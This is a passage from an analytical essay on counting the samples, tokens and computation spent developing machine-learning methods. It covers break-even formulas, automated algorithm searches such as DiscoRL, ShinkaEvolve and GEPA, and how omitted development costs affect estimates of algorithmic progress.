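If development takes D samples and the method saves s samples on each later task, it pays for itself after

D / s tasks

For methods A and B in the invented example, this is 5.6 million ÷ 200,000, or 28 agents.

PACT gives a realistic value for s, 17.7 minutes of robot time per task. Suppose its development had taken 100 hours on the robot, which is an invented figure. It would then pay for itself after 339 tasks:

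| Use | Tasks | Robot time saved | Saving minus development | Development per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 1 | 18 minutes | −99.7 hours | 100 hours |
| Occasional | 30 | 8.9 hours | −91 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Mass | 10,000 | 2,950 hours | +2,850 hours | 36 seconds |

If a method is used for only one task, development accounts for nearly all of the total time, and the shorter training time makes almost no difference. With 10,000 tasks, it hardly matters whether development took 100 hours or 200. Very large searches, such as the automated one that produced the learning rule DiscoRL, are therefore worthwhile only if their results are widely used.

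The formula assumes that every user can use the method unchanged. If each new task needs t minutes of extra tuning, the break-even point becomes D / (s − t). Ten minutes of tuning would raise it from 339 tasks to 779, and with 18 minutes PACT would never make up for the robot time used to develop it. A better method may also replace PACT before enough people have used it.

D and s must be in the same unit, and the choice of unit can reverse the answer. Suppose the tuning in the ant example, which used 3 billion simulated steps, saves one failed run of 40,000 real steps on each later task. It would take 75,000 tasks to save as many steps as the tuning used. But the tuning cost $75 and each avoided run saves $120, so in dollars it pays for itself on the first task.

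The same can be true of the work needed to build a simulator. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that setting up a simulator took about one working day, and that it was used for four tasks. For one of these, opening a drawer, collecting 200 real demonstrations took about two days. With the simulator, 20 real demonstrations gave better results than 200 without it. This saved about 1.8 days of collection, so the simulator would have been worth setting up for that task alone, if we ignore about 11 hours of unattended computing. D here includes only the work on the simulator, not the work of inventing the training method.

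Researchers can reuse both settings and data from development. As and colleagues ran four trials in a row on each robot, and in each trial the agent could learn from the recordings of the previous ones. Later trials learned faster on all three robots. The learning curve of the fourth trial still starts at zero, although the agent already had real data from three earlier trials. A laboratory that has such recordings can use that curve to plan its next run, but a laboratory without them has to add the samples collected in the earlier trials.

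### Who should bear the development cost

Once many people use a method, its development cost can go to the inventor, to the users in equal shares, or to nobody. Suppose development took 100 hours of robot time and 50 users then train for one hour each:

| Rule | Inventor | Each user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inventor bears it | 100 hours | 1 hour | 150 hours |
| The users share it | 0 | 3 hours | 150 hours |
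| Nobody bears it after publication | 0 | 1 hour | 50 hours |

Attributing all development samples to a method's inventor is the easiest rule to apply, because only the inventor can keep the records. It also counts each sample exactly once. But it makes a method that thousands of people use look as wasteful as one that nobody uses, and it overstates the sample efficiency of anyone who builds on earlier work, which established laboratories usually do.

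Dividing the hours among users corrects this, but nobody knows in advance how many users there will be. If the hours were divided among the users so far, the first user's share would be 100 hours and the fiftieth user's would be two, although both did the same thing. Any figure published with the method would therefore depend on a forecast of the number of users, and inventors have a reason to be optimistic because a higher forecast makes each share smaller.

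An engineer choosing between two published methods should ignore the samples used to develop them, because neither choice can recover those samples. But if the whole field leaves them out, 100 of the 150 hours go uncounted, and someone deciding whether to fund the next method would conclude that developing it takes no samples.

The best rule is therefore to attribute a method's development samples to its inventor in any record of samples used in research, and to leave them out when a user chooses between finished methods. Dividing these samples equally is useful mainly in hindsight, for judging whether the method was worth inventing.

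### Failed projects

None of these rules covers projects that never produced a method. Suppose one project in ten succeeds and each takes 100 hours. A success then costs 1,000 hours on average, and PACT's break-even point would rise from 339 tasks to about 3,390. If teams abandon failures after 20 hours, the average is 280 hours and the break-even point about 949. In general, with a success rate of p,

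cost per success = cost of a successful project + (1 − p)/p × cost of a failed one

This follows the same logic as counting the samples used by the losing configurations in a hyperparameter search toward the winner's total. Someone who funds many projects also pays for the failures, so the higher figure is the right one for them.

Counting samples from failed projects against one particular method is less convincing. All the losing configurations in a search result from a single decision to run it, but a failed project at another laboratory might have gone ahead anyway. Some failures also help several later successes by ruling out an idea, and there is no obvious way to divide their samples among those successes. An even greater practical problem is that teams rarely publish failures, so nobody knows p or how long the failed projects lasted. An average over published methods therefore understates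 how many samples it takes to find one, even if every published paper reports its own development samples in full.

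## When the search for better algorithms is automated

A program that searches for better algorithms can log every experiment it runs, including the failures that research teams rarely publish. Nobody could count the samples used to develop PPO or Rainbow, because many laboratories contributed over many years and kept few complete records. An automated search has a definite start and end, so the samples in its log can be totaled. But the log leaves out the work of building the program and, for searches that use a language model, the earlier experiments described in the model's training data.

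### DiscoRL

In reinforcement learning, the update rule determines how an agent changes in response to experience. Researchers usually write it as an equation. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, used a neural network instead, called the meta-network, and published the resulting rule in *Nature* as DiscoRL. Their search repeats four steps:

1. A large population of agents plays, each in its own environment. Every agent produces a policy and a set of predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance.
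2. The meta-network takes an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss that the agent should reduce. Its weights are random at first, so the first update rule is random too.
3. All the agents update themselves using the same meta-network.
4. The program estimates how well the agents now perform, calculates which small change to the meta-network would have made them better, and makes that change.

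When the search is over, the meta-network can train new agents in other environments.

The first version, Disco57, came from training on the 57 standard Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it without changes on held-out tasks from ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. They then added both to the training environments to produce Disco103, and tested the two versions on three more unseen games: Crafter, NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat leading algorithms on several benchmarks, and that it improved with more, and more varied, training environments.

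The automated search by Oh and colleagues found its best rule after about 600 million steps per Atari game, or 34.2 billion steps over the 57 games. They equate this to three ordinary experiments and say it is arguably more efficient than discovering a rule by hand.

If an ordinary experiment is the usual 200 million frames per game, the reported "steps" must be frames. In that case, at four frames per action, the search used 8.6 billion interactions.

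### Was it cheaper than human research?

The total for human researchers is unknown, but it could plausibly be above or below 34.2 billion frames. A team that compared ten variants on all 57 games, with one run each, would use 114 billion frames. If it compared them on only five games and then ran the winner on all 57, it would use 21.4 billion.

However, a rule that competes with the best human designs should be compared with the whole line of research behind those designs, rather than with a single project. Testing each of Rainbow's six improvements in just one full experiment would take six experiments, twice DiscoRL's three. The claim is therefore plausible if this is the comparison it makes.

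But then the samples used to develop the search method that produced DiscoRL should count as well, and the figure of 34.2 billion leaves them out. Oh et al. describe a framework for handling hundreds of parallel agents and several techniques for making the calculation in step 4 practical, some of which had their own papers. They presumably tested these on trial searches.

The figure also covers only the search up to the point where the best rule appeared, but anyone running such a search has to continue for a while to check that nothing better follows. Because step 4 is computationally intensive, three experiments' worth of frames in the search probably took much more computation than three ordinary experiments.

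Under the break-even rule, if DiscoRL saves 100 million steps on each later task, the savings equal the steps used in the search after 342 tasks. DeepMind has also released Disco103, which was trained on more environments. If it needed 600 million steps in each of its 103 environments, the total would be 61.8 billion steps and the break-even point would be 618 tasks. Ten trial searches of the original size would add 3,420 tasks to the break-even point.

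Other automated methods use evolution or ask a language model to propose code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods on criteria that include the number of samples used and training time. This makes it easier to judge whether a better rule was worth the search.

### HARBOR

Language-model agents can also take over the engineering around an existing algorithm. *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets up a robot simulator, writes the task and the reward function, and tunes the learning algorithm. Several agents test different configurations in parallel. After each round, a main agent summarizes what worked and decides what to try next.

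Li and colleagues tuned PPO, SAC and TD3 on 12 simulated tasks and report large gains in sample efficiency. A simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, needed 53.5 million steps to reach a target score with PPO's default settings and 21.5 million with HARBOR's settings.

These figures compare the default settings with the best configuration HARBOR found, each averaged over five seeds, and don't include the tuning runs. The tuned settings save 32 million steps per run. A tuning trial as long as the default run would use 1.7 times that many, so ten such trials would use as many steps as the tuned settings save over 17 runs.

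On the four locomotion tasks, HARBOR's configurations reached the target with 60.4% fewer steps on average, but this average covers only two of the 12 combinations of task and algorithm. In the other ten, the default settings never reached the target. Li and colleagues set the target at 80% of the best final score from either HARBOR's configurations or the default settings, so a very successful tuned run also raises the target for the default settings.

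HARBOR saves lessons from earlier projects, so later ones appear to take less work. HARBOR took four hours to design a reward for stacking three cubes. When Li and colleagues had it redesign the reward using the saved experience, it took 30 minutes. Thirty minutes is a fair estimate for someone who already has that experience, but designing and redesigning the reward took four and a half hours in total.

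Another experiment removed HARBOR's templates, reference material and human advice. Successful stages fell from 48 out of 50 to 32, and the cost of model usage rose from $71 to $120. So HARBOR's low running cost depends partly on earlier work by people.

### The search for a search method

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) gives unusually complete figures for both a search and the development of the program that ran it. The program makes a language model follow the scientific method. In each round, the model states a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes code, tests it and compares the result with the prediction. When progress stalls, a second agent suggests a different way of looking at the problem.

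The task was to find short recurring patterns in DNA. The program wrote an algorithm called DALE, which ran 11 times as fast as the standard tool STREME and scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, compared with STREME's 0.803. A score of 1 means the algorithm separates real sequences from shuffled ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

| What the count includes | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The final search, up to its best score | 10.2 million |
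| The whole final search | 97.9 million |
| The final search and all earlier development | 229.0 million |

The first search, part of the earlier development, stalled after 49 runs in a row without an improvement. Smith traced this to test data that were a poor guide to real performance and a program that deleted its diagnostic reports before the agent could read them. A research team might never have mentioned such a failure, but here it accounts for 97.6 million tokens.

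Smith estimates that a new problem would take about 100 million tokens, since the program now exists. The development cost can then be spread over several searches. If developing the search method took M and each of k searches takes S, then

cost per search = S + M/k

If M is 131 million tokens and S is 98 million, one search uses 229 million tokens, ten searches use an average of 111 million each, and a hundred use an average of 99 million each.

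The same reasoning applies at higher levels. The Little Scientist borrowed its central idea from an earlier program called autoresearch and runs on a general platform for agents. If we count their development, we also have to count the development of whatever they were based on, and there is no obvious place to stop. The higher levels matter less if each level serves many more projects than the one below it, because each project's share of their development is then very small. But if a search method is used once and then replaced, k = 1 and all of its development counts toward that one search.

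The development may also have been unnecessary. After the original search, Smith tested ten versions of the program, most of them with parts removed. The comparison was with asking the same model for 15 independent solutions and keeping the best, which is a point on a best-of-n curve. These are three of the results on the benchmark used during the search:

| Method | Average score after 15 attempts |
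|---|---|
| Full program | 0.794 |
| Best of 15 independent solutions (expected) | 0.846 |
| Repeated attempts with a minimal prompt | 0.890 |

The full program used 111 million tokens per run, while 15 independent solutions took about 15 million. Only the version with a minimal prompt clearly beat independent sampling from both sets of solutions that Smith collected.

On 53 held-out datasets, the advantage of the minimal prompt disappeared. The best algorithms from the full program, the minimal prompt and independent sampling scored 0.877, 0.874 and 0.876, respectively. Each is the highest of many scores, picked after testing on the held-out data. The best algorithm from independent sampling had scored only 0.802 on the development benchmark, so someone choosing by that benchmark would not have picked it.

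More searching could lower the held-out score. In one run, that score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the score on the development benchmark kept rising.

The total of 229 million tokens doesn't include these tests. If Smith counted tokens consistently, the ten runs of the full program alone took 1.1 billion, nearly five times as many as developing it and finding DALE. Smith concludes that language-model agents in general extract what is already in their weights rather than reason beyond it. The experiments used only one model, GLM-4.7, on one problem, which is not enough to support such a broad conclusion. But they do give a strong reason to test an elaborate search method against plain sampling before developing it further.

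### Similar scores at different costs

Two automated searches can reach nearly the same score at very different costs. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked four language-model agents to improve a smaller model by designing its training data. The agents could try one dataset after another, but the smaller model, the training system and the tests stayed the same. Each search had up to 16 hours and $500 for training and running the smaller model.

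The 24 searches cost between $4.80 and $363.77, with a median of $62.51. Here are two searches by different agents on each of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Cheaper search | More expensive search |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 64% for $5 | 65% for $10 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 42% for $60 | 46% for $196 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 53% for $64 | 49% for $121 |
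| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 20% for $69 | 12% for $187 |

A table with only the scores would rank one agent above the other on GPQA for a difference of one question out of 100, and would omit that one search cost twice as much. The differences between agents may not be stable, though, because Meng and colleagues ran each agent only once on each benchmark.

Spending more helped in one direct comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, one agent scored 35% at its normal reasoning setting and 52% at a higher one, while the cost rose from $182 to $402. Each setting was run only once.

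In 23 of the 24 searches, the agent continued after reaching its best score. The last attempt scored below the best in 18 of these and equalled it in five. No attempt can exceed the best score by definition, so this doesn't prove that the agents stopped learning from feedback. But on Terminal-Bench, each agent spent between $24 and $97 after reaching its best score, and a count that ended there would omit this spending.

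The dollar figures are also incomplete. They cover only attempts that produced a valid score, and they seem to leave out the cost of running the research agents, since they refer to the service that trained and ran the smaller model.

### What counts as one evaluation

Claims of sample efficiency are especially hard to interpret in code evolution, where a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and test results determine which ones to build on. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) presents a system that keeps an archive of programs and picks a parent from it, favouring programs that score well and have few descendants. A language model then edits or rewrites the parent. If the result is too similar to an existing program, the system can reject it without running it.

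ShinkaEvolve's best-known result is on the problem of placing 26 circles in a square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat the solution found by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve with only 150 programs, while earlier systems typically needed thousands.

Each of the 150 samples is one program, but a program can itself try many layouts of the circles. The winning program arranges the circles in a spiral, then improves the layout with two optimization methods and restarts when it gets stuck. The count excludes the layouts that programs try, as well as rejected programs, which the language model still had to write.

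Evaluations can be much larger on other tasks. Lange and colleagues also evolved "scaffolds", procedures that call a small language model several times to solve a problem from the AIME mathematics competition. The search ran for 75 generations, and each scaffold attempted 30 problems three times, with up to ten model calls per attempt. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) puts the number of scaffolds actually evaluated at about 60. Sixty evaluations contain 5,400 attempts and up to 54,000 model calls.

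Even 90 attempts per scaffold were too few to identify the best one reliably. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the winning scaffolds more often, their scores on the original problems fell, which suggests that they had won partly by luck, like the hyperparameters chosen on lucky seeds. Reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a percentage point would take about 60 attempts per problem, over 20 times the usual number. The researchers recommend testing every scaffold briefly and retesting only the most promising. Retesting the top fifth would take about half as many attempts as testing all of them thoroughly.

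A count of generations can also leave out the work that produced the starting point. Lange and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve for 50 generations on a set of programming contests, starting from the best solutions another agent had found, and those 50 generations don't include that agent's search.

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing gives the best known result and suggests where to put large and small circles and which optimization software to use. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a plain one. It found the record packing in all three runs with the hints but in only one without them, though with so few runs the difference could easily be due to chance. If the true success rate without hints is one in three, a user would need three runs on average to find the record, or 450 programs at 150 per run.

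They suspect that someone wrote the hints after watching ShinkaEvolve make mistakes in earlier runs. The same prompt made two simpler methods worse, as one would expect if the hints addressed ShinkaEvolve's particular errors. If so, those earlier runs were development samples, and the sample count omits them even though the prompt draws on their results.

### Simple methods with the same budget

Gideoni and colleagues designed the two simpler methods as baselines to test whether code evolution needs to be so complicated. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second generates a batch of programs, shows the model three randomly chosen programs that ran without errors, with their scores, and asks for another batch. ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings of its own, while the second baseline has three and the first has none.

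Each method had $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems and used models from the same Gemini family and the same plain prompts:

| Comparison with ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Batches |
|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems, $20 each | Equal or better on 4 | Equal or better on 6 |
| Ten programming contests, 50 programs each | Better on 8 | Better on 8 |

On the mathematical problems, independent sampling did worse than ShinkaEvolve more often than not, so ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery may help there. But ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and the second baseline did about as well as ShinkaEvolve. Measuring the budget in programs instead of dollars lowered the baselines' results only slightly.

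Gideoni and colleagues also adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour, because the defaults weren't competitive. This is the opposite of what happened to Rainbow in the first Atari 100k comparison, and it makes the baselines' results more convincing.

A better description of the problem helped more than any choice of search method. One of the nine problems asks for a function that minimizes a mathematical bound. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the other methods reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions without numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. The count of programs doesn't include the human work of rewriting the problem.

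### Validation runs in prompt optimization

Prompt optimization changes the instructions given to a language model but not its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) compares one such method, also called GEPA, with GRPO, which trains the weights by reinforcement learning. The paper reports that GEPA scored 6% higher on average over six tasks and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts, where a rollout is one attempt at a task, including its scoring. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, so a 35-fold reduction leaves about 690.

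GEPA tries the current prompt on a few examples. A language model reads the attempts and the feedback, then writes a new prompt, which GEPA tries on the same examples. If the score improves, GEPA also runs the new prompt on a separate validation set, and at the end it returns the prompt with the highest average there. With b examples per trial and n in the validation set, the cost is

- 2b rollouts for a prompt that fails the first test;
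- 2b + n rollouts for a prompt that passes.

If b is 3 and n is 100, for example, a failed prompt uses 6 rollouts and a successful one uses 106. Leaving out validation would understate the rollouts used for a successful prompt by a factor of almost 18. In Agrawal and colleagues' published algorithm, validation rollouts count toward the same budget as other rollouts, which is the right way to count them because they help choose the final prompt.

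Under this definition, rollouts do not include the calls in which the language model analyses attempts and writes new prompts. The saving therefore covers only attempts at the task, and the saving in total computation could be larger or smaller. Neither figure includes the work of developing GEPA or choosing settings for GRPO.

### What the language model already contains

Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's efficiency partly to the prior knowledge in language models. That knowledge is a form of earlier development work. If an agent suggests a good learning rate for PPO on its first attempt, its log contains one trial, but the suggestion may depend on thousands of published experiments in the model's training data.

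For example, Smith notes that two of DALE's main components, counting short sequences and refining patterns by a standard statistical method, were already well established in the field. The agents in the later tests could also search the web, and they mostly looked up known DNA patterns and descriptions of existing algorithms. DiscoRL's meta-network, by contrast, started from random weights, so its 34.2 billion steps include everything the network itself learned. But its agents, training environments and form of search still came from people who knew the earlier research.

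Adding a model's training tokens to the count wouldn't solve the problem, because most of those tokens are unrelated to DNA or circle packing, and the relevant ones rarely show how many samples the experiments behind them used.

A model's training cutoff partly shows what it could have known before the search began. Gideoni and colleagues point out that the Gemini 2.5 models' knowledge ended in January 2025, several months before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so the models couldn't have memorized those answers. The models could still have learned the optimization methods that lead to those answers.

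Comparing two search methods is easier, because researchers can give both the same model and the same prompt. The model's knowledge then helps both, though not necessarily by the same amount. Without this control, if a newer system solved the circle problem with 50 programs instead of 150, the improvement could come from a better search or from a newer model whose training data included ShinkaEvolve's solution.

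## What development costs do to estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the samples or computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Forecasters use its rate to judge, for example, when robots will learn quickly enough to be worth training for ordinary jobs, or how soon a small company could afford a model as good as today's best. Nearly all published rates are based only on final training runs. They may still be right, because a rate depends on how the samples or computation used change over time, not on their total amount.

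### How Dorner measured the trend

Dorner's survey of published learning curves is still the main attempt to measure how quickly sample efficiency improves in reinforcement learning. For Atari, the survey used the median score over 57 games, with the results of DQN and three of its successors as targets.

Dorner plotted the lowest sample count achieved by each publication date and fitted an exponential curve to these points. A paper that set no record adds another point at the old level, so long periods without progress lower the estimated rate. Fitting only the papers that broke the record would hide such periods.

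| Tasks | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 10 to 18 months | – |
| Simulated control, with the exact state of the simulator as input | 5 to 24 months | 11 months |
| Simulated control, with images as input | 4 to 9 months | 5 months |

These figures cover progress only up to 2020. The Atari estimate also depends on the target score. It is 11 months for DQN's score and 18 months for C51's higher score, but the record for reaching C51's score in the fewest samples changed only once in three years. The benchmark for control from images dates from 2018, so its fast rates are based on about two years of results. Dorner points out that if the trend on one of that benchmark's tasks continued, an agent would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

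Holding the score constant matters because Atari agents were also using far more data. The best median score doubled about every 12 months when agents could use any number of frames, but only about every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the apparent progress came from using more samples.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with newer agents. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) summarizes the survey's results as a single rate, a doubling every 11 months from 2015 to 2019, and uses it as the output of reinforcement learning research when estimating the returns to research effort.

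Individual results show that progress continued after 2020. Agent57, the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, needed nearly 80 billion frames. *Human-Level Atari 200x Faster* introduced MEME, which needed about 400 million, 200 times fewer. This reduction can't be used to estimate a trend, because Agent57 used data very inefficiently to reach its scores.

### When omitted costs change the rate

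Let F be the number of samples in the final run of the best method so far, and let k be the development multiplier, so that the total is k × F. Suppose F halves every T_final months and k doubles every T_k months. After t months, the total is

k₀ · 2^(t/T_k) × F₀ · 2^(−t/T_final) = k₀F₀ · 2^(−t · (1/T_final − 1/T_k))

The time in which the total halves, T_total, therefore follows from

1/T_total = 1/T_final − 1/T_k

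If k is constant, the last term is zero and the final-run rate is correct, whether k is 1.5 or 25. If k changes, the two rates differ. These are the results when final runs halve every 12 months:

| Development multiplier k | Total samples |
|---|---|
| Halves every 24 months | Halve every 8 months |
| Stays constant | Halve every 12 months |
| Doubles every 24 months | Halve every 24 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | Stay constant |
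| Doubles every 6 months | Double every 12 months |

In the third row, a method might start with a final run of 100 million samples and a multiplier of 5, for a total of 500 million. Two years later, the final run takes 25 million samples and the multiplier is 10, for a total of 250 million. Published learning curves would show a fourfold gain, but the number of samples used to develop and train a method would only have halved.

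A doubling time of 11 months means a 21-fold gain in four years. If k had doubled over the same four years, the total would have halved about every 14 months, which is close enough to 11 that a change in k of that size can safely be ignored. But if k had risen from 1.5 to 25, roughly the lowest and highest values measured for whole projects, the total would have fallen by only a fifth, and the rise in k would have cancelled nearly all the progress.

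### Has the multiplier grown?

As final runs need fewer samples, k may grow even if researchers keep working in the same way. Suppose a team always tests 20 configurations for 200 million frames each, or 4 billion frames in total, and counts the best run as the final one. If its method needs all 200 million frames to match DQN's score, k is 20. If a later method needs only 10 million, k is 400, because the final run needs 20 times fewer frames but the team still uses 4 billion in total.

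The team could have stopped each run at DQN's score, but most researchers want higher scores. In Dorner's data, the largest Atari projects increased their training from 200 million to 90 billion frames per game in about five years. Many of those frames went toward better play, so it would be unfair to count them all as frames needed to reach DQN's score. But if a survey keeps its target fixed while researchers pursue higher ones, we can't assume that k stayed constant.

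Direct evidence is scarce. The Allen Institute for AI is the only developer discussed here with figures for two generations of models. Its multiplier, measured in GPU-hours, rose from 1.7 to 5.6. Denain and Wu's figures cover only one period for each company, so they show no trend. Newer reinforcement learning algorithms have more hyperparameters, which suggests larger searches, though some of them need less tuning than their predecessors. As Hernandez and Brown noted, an invention that makes training work with a wider range of settings lowers k.

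Hardware growth is weak evidence in the other direction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the computation used in notable training runs grows 4- to 5-fold. If both rates held for a single company, final runs would take a growing share of its computing and k would fall. But the first figure includes chips that serve customers, and the two estimates cover different periods.

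The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs, gives a rare view of what improvements cost over time. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two frequent contributors for *Expenditure Horizon*. Their answers implied that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record since January 2025, and the estimated effort stayed roughly stable. METR had expected improvements to become harder to find, but it calls the estimates highly uncertain.

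Even when the cost per improvement is stable, k rises because the runs keep getting cheaper. In March 2026, the record was 85.56 seconds. A run of that length costs about 57 cents at $3 per GPU-hour, so a 1% improvement saves about half a cent per run, and it would take more than 400,000 runs to recover the cost of finding it. Contributors' work is worthwhile mainly if their ideas are useful elsewhere, as some are. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, is now widely used.

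### Later papers tuned harder for low data

A rising k means that the trend leaves out samples used in research and development. Readers can also mistake gains from tuning for gains from new ideas. Most early deep reinforcement learning papers aimed for high final scores, and simulated samples were easy to generate, so researchers had little reason to look for settings that needed fewer samples. Once they became interested in low-data learning, they began to choose settings for it, which lowers sample counts even if the algorithm stays the same.

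Dorner gives the example of Rainbow, whose sample efficiency improved more than tenfold through better hyperparameters alone. At a doubling time of 11 months, a tenfold gain equals about three years of progress. The re-tuned versions were tested on too few games to be included in Dorner's 57-game trend, but Dorner thinks comparable gains are plausible for other algorithms that replay stored experience. Dorner also suspects that a deliberate focus on sample efficiency partly explains the fast progress in control from images.

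The gains from ideas and tuning multiply, so their rates add up:

1/T_measured = 1/T_ideas + 1/T_tuning

If a tenfold gain from tuning had been spread evenly over the four years from 2015 to 2019, new ideas would account for only about a twofold gain out of the 21-fold total. They would then have doubled efficiency every 46 months instead of every 11. This assumption is extreme, but no existing measurements would give a better one.

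Dorner argues that the effect was smaller. If early algorithms had been tuned much worse for sample efficiency than later ones, their sample counts should lie well above the fitted curve, and they mostly don't. This check would reveal a sudden change in what researchers tuned for, but it could miss a gradual one, because a gradual change would make the whole curve steeper and the early points would still fit it.

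Tuning can also raise k while shortening the final run. If a team tries 16 times as many configurations as before and cuts the final run to a tenth of its previous length, the published curve shows a tenfold improvement, but the team has used 1.6 times as many samples in total.

Dorner warns that progress might slow significantly if past gains came more from tuning than from better algorithms, because tuning has diminishing returns and its results often don't transfer to new settings. To separate the two, Dorner suggests tuning each published algorithm for low data and re-running it. That would be expensive, but studying even a few important algorithms would help.

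### Computation in image and language models

Studies of image recognition and language models have the same problem, although they count computation instead of samples. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months. They attribute part of the difference to AlexNet's low accuracy and argue that a higher target would have shown faster progress. On Atari, higher targets mostly showed slower progress, so no general rule can correct an estimate that used an easy target.

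The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The total gain in efficiency over the period was about 22,000-fold.

These studies also count only the training of the finished model, but a change in k distorts the estimate less when measured progress is faster. If k had risen tenfold between 2012 and 2023, the gain in total computation would still be 2,200-fold. The halving time would rise from 8.4 to about 11 months, which is a smaller change than the statistical uncertainty in the estimate.

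A study's choice of models may matter more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the economist Parker Whitfill has argued the 22,000-fold figure could be about ten times too high, because newer models also used more computation, and the effect of better algorithms is hard to separate from the effect of that extra computation.

### Gains that depend on scale

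Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements from the period, and measured each improvement's compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs computation C to reach some performance and a new one needs C/f to reach the same performance, the gain is f.

Most of the improvements had gains below 2x. Together, the improvements gave 7.9x, less than the 21.7x from multiplying their separate gains, because some of them overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, such as better data. That brought the total to 76x, which is still almost 300 times too small.

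Most of the gap can be explained if some gains grow with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with the older LSTMs. To reach an easy target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. They extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023:

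| Source of the gain | Compute-equivalent gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352 |
| Dividing computation better between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Progress was much slower for a developer with little compute. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

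The figure of 352 is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and uneven tuning may have inflated it. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for both, but acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might make LSTMs scale better. If so, part of the largest gain in the history of language models would be due to a poorly tuned baseline, as part of Rainbow's gain was.

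The measured rate also depends on what the new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero. The 63% growth comes entirely from larger budgets, since nothing new is invented after the first model in this example.

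In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured progress more directly by looking for newer models that matched an earlier leading model with less computation. The earlier models they chose cover too narrow a range of training budgets to show whether the gains depend on scale.

### What cheap experiments miss

If gains grow with scale, they affect development costs as well as trends. Developers keep k low by testing ideas on small models. Each test for SmolLM3, for example, took 0.16% of the final run's computation. Small tests work for improvements that help equally at every scale, but can fail for those that help mainly at large scale.

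Suppose a new architecture has a gain of 8 in the final run, and the gain halves whenever the budget is ten times smaller. A team with ten such ideas to test would see this:

| Size of each test, compared with the final run | Gain in the test | Cost of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5, a loss | 0.1% of a final run |
| 0.1% | 1, no effect | 1% of a final run |
| 1% | 2 | 10% of a final run |
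| 10% | 4 | 1 final run |
| 100% | 8 | 10 final runs |

If the team tested at 0.1%, it would conclude that the architecture makes no difference and drop it. Finding even half of the architecture's benefit would double the cost of the project.

Small experiments have misled researchers. An influential 2020 study recommended spending most additional computation on larger models rather than more data. This was a mistake, which later researchers traced partly to the small models in the study's experiments. Correcting it accounts for the gain of 3.7 in the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues, who conclude that a limit on computing power would make improvements harder to discover as well as to use. The need for experiments to grow along with final runs also suggests that k can't fall very far.

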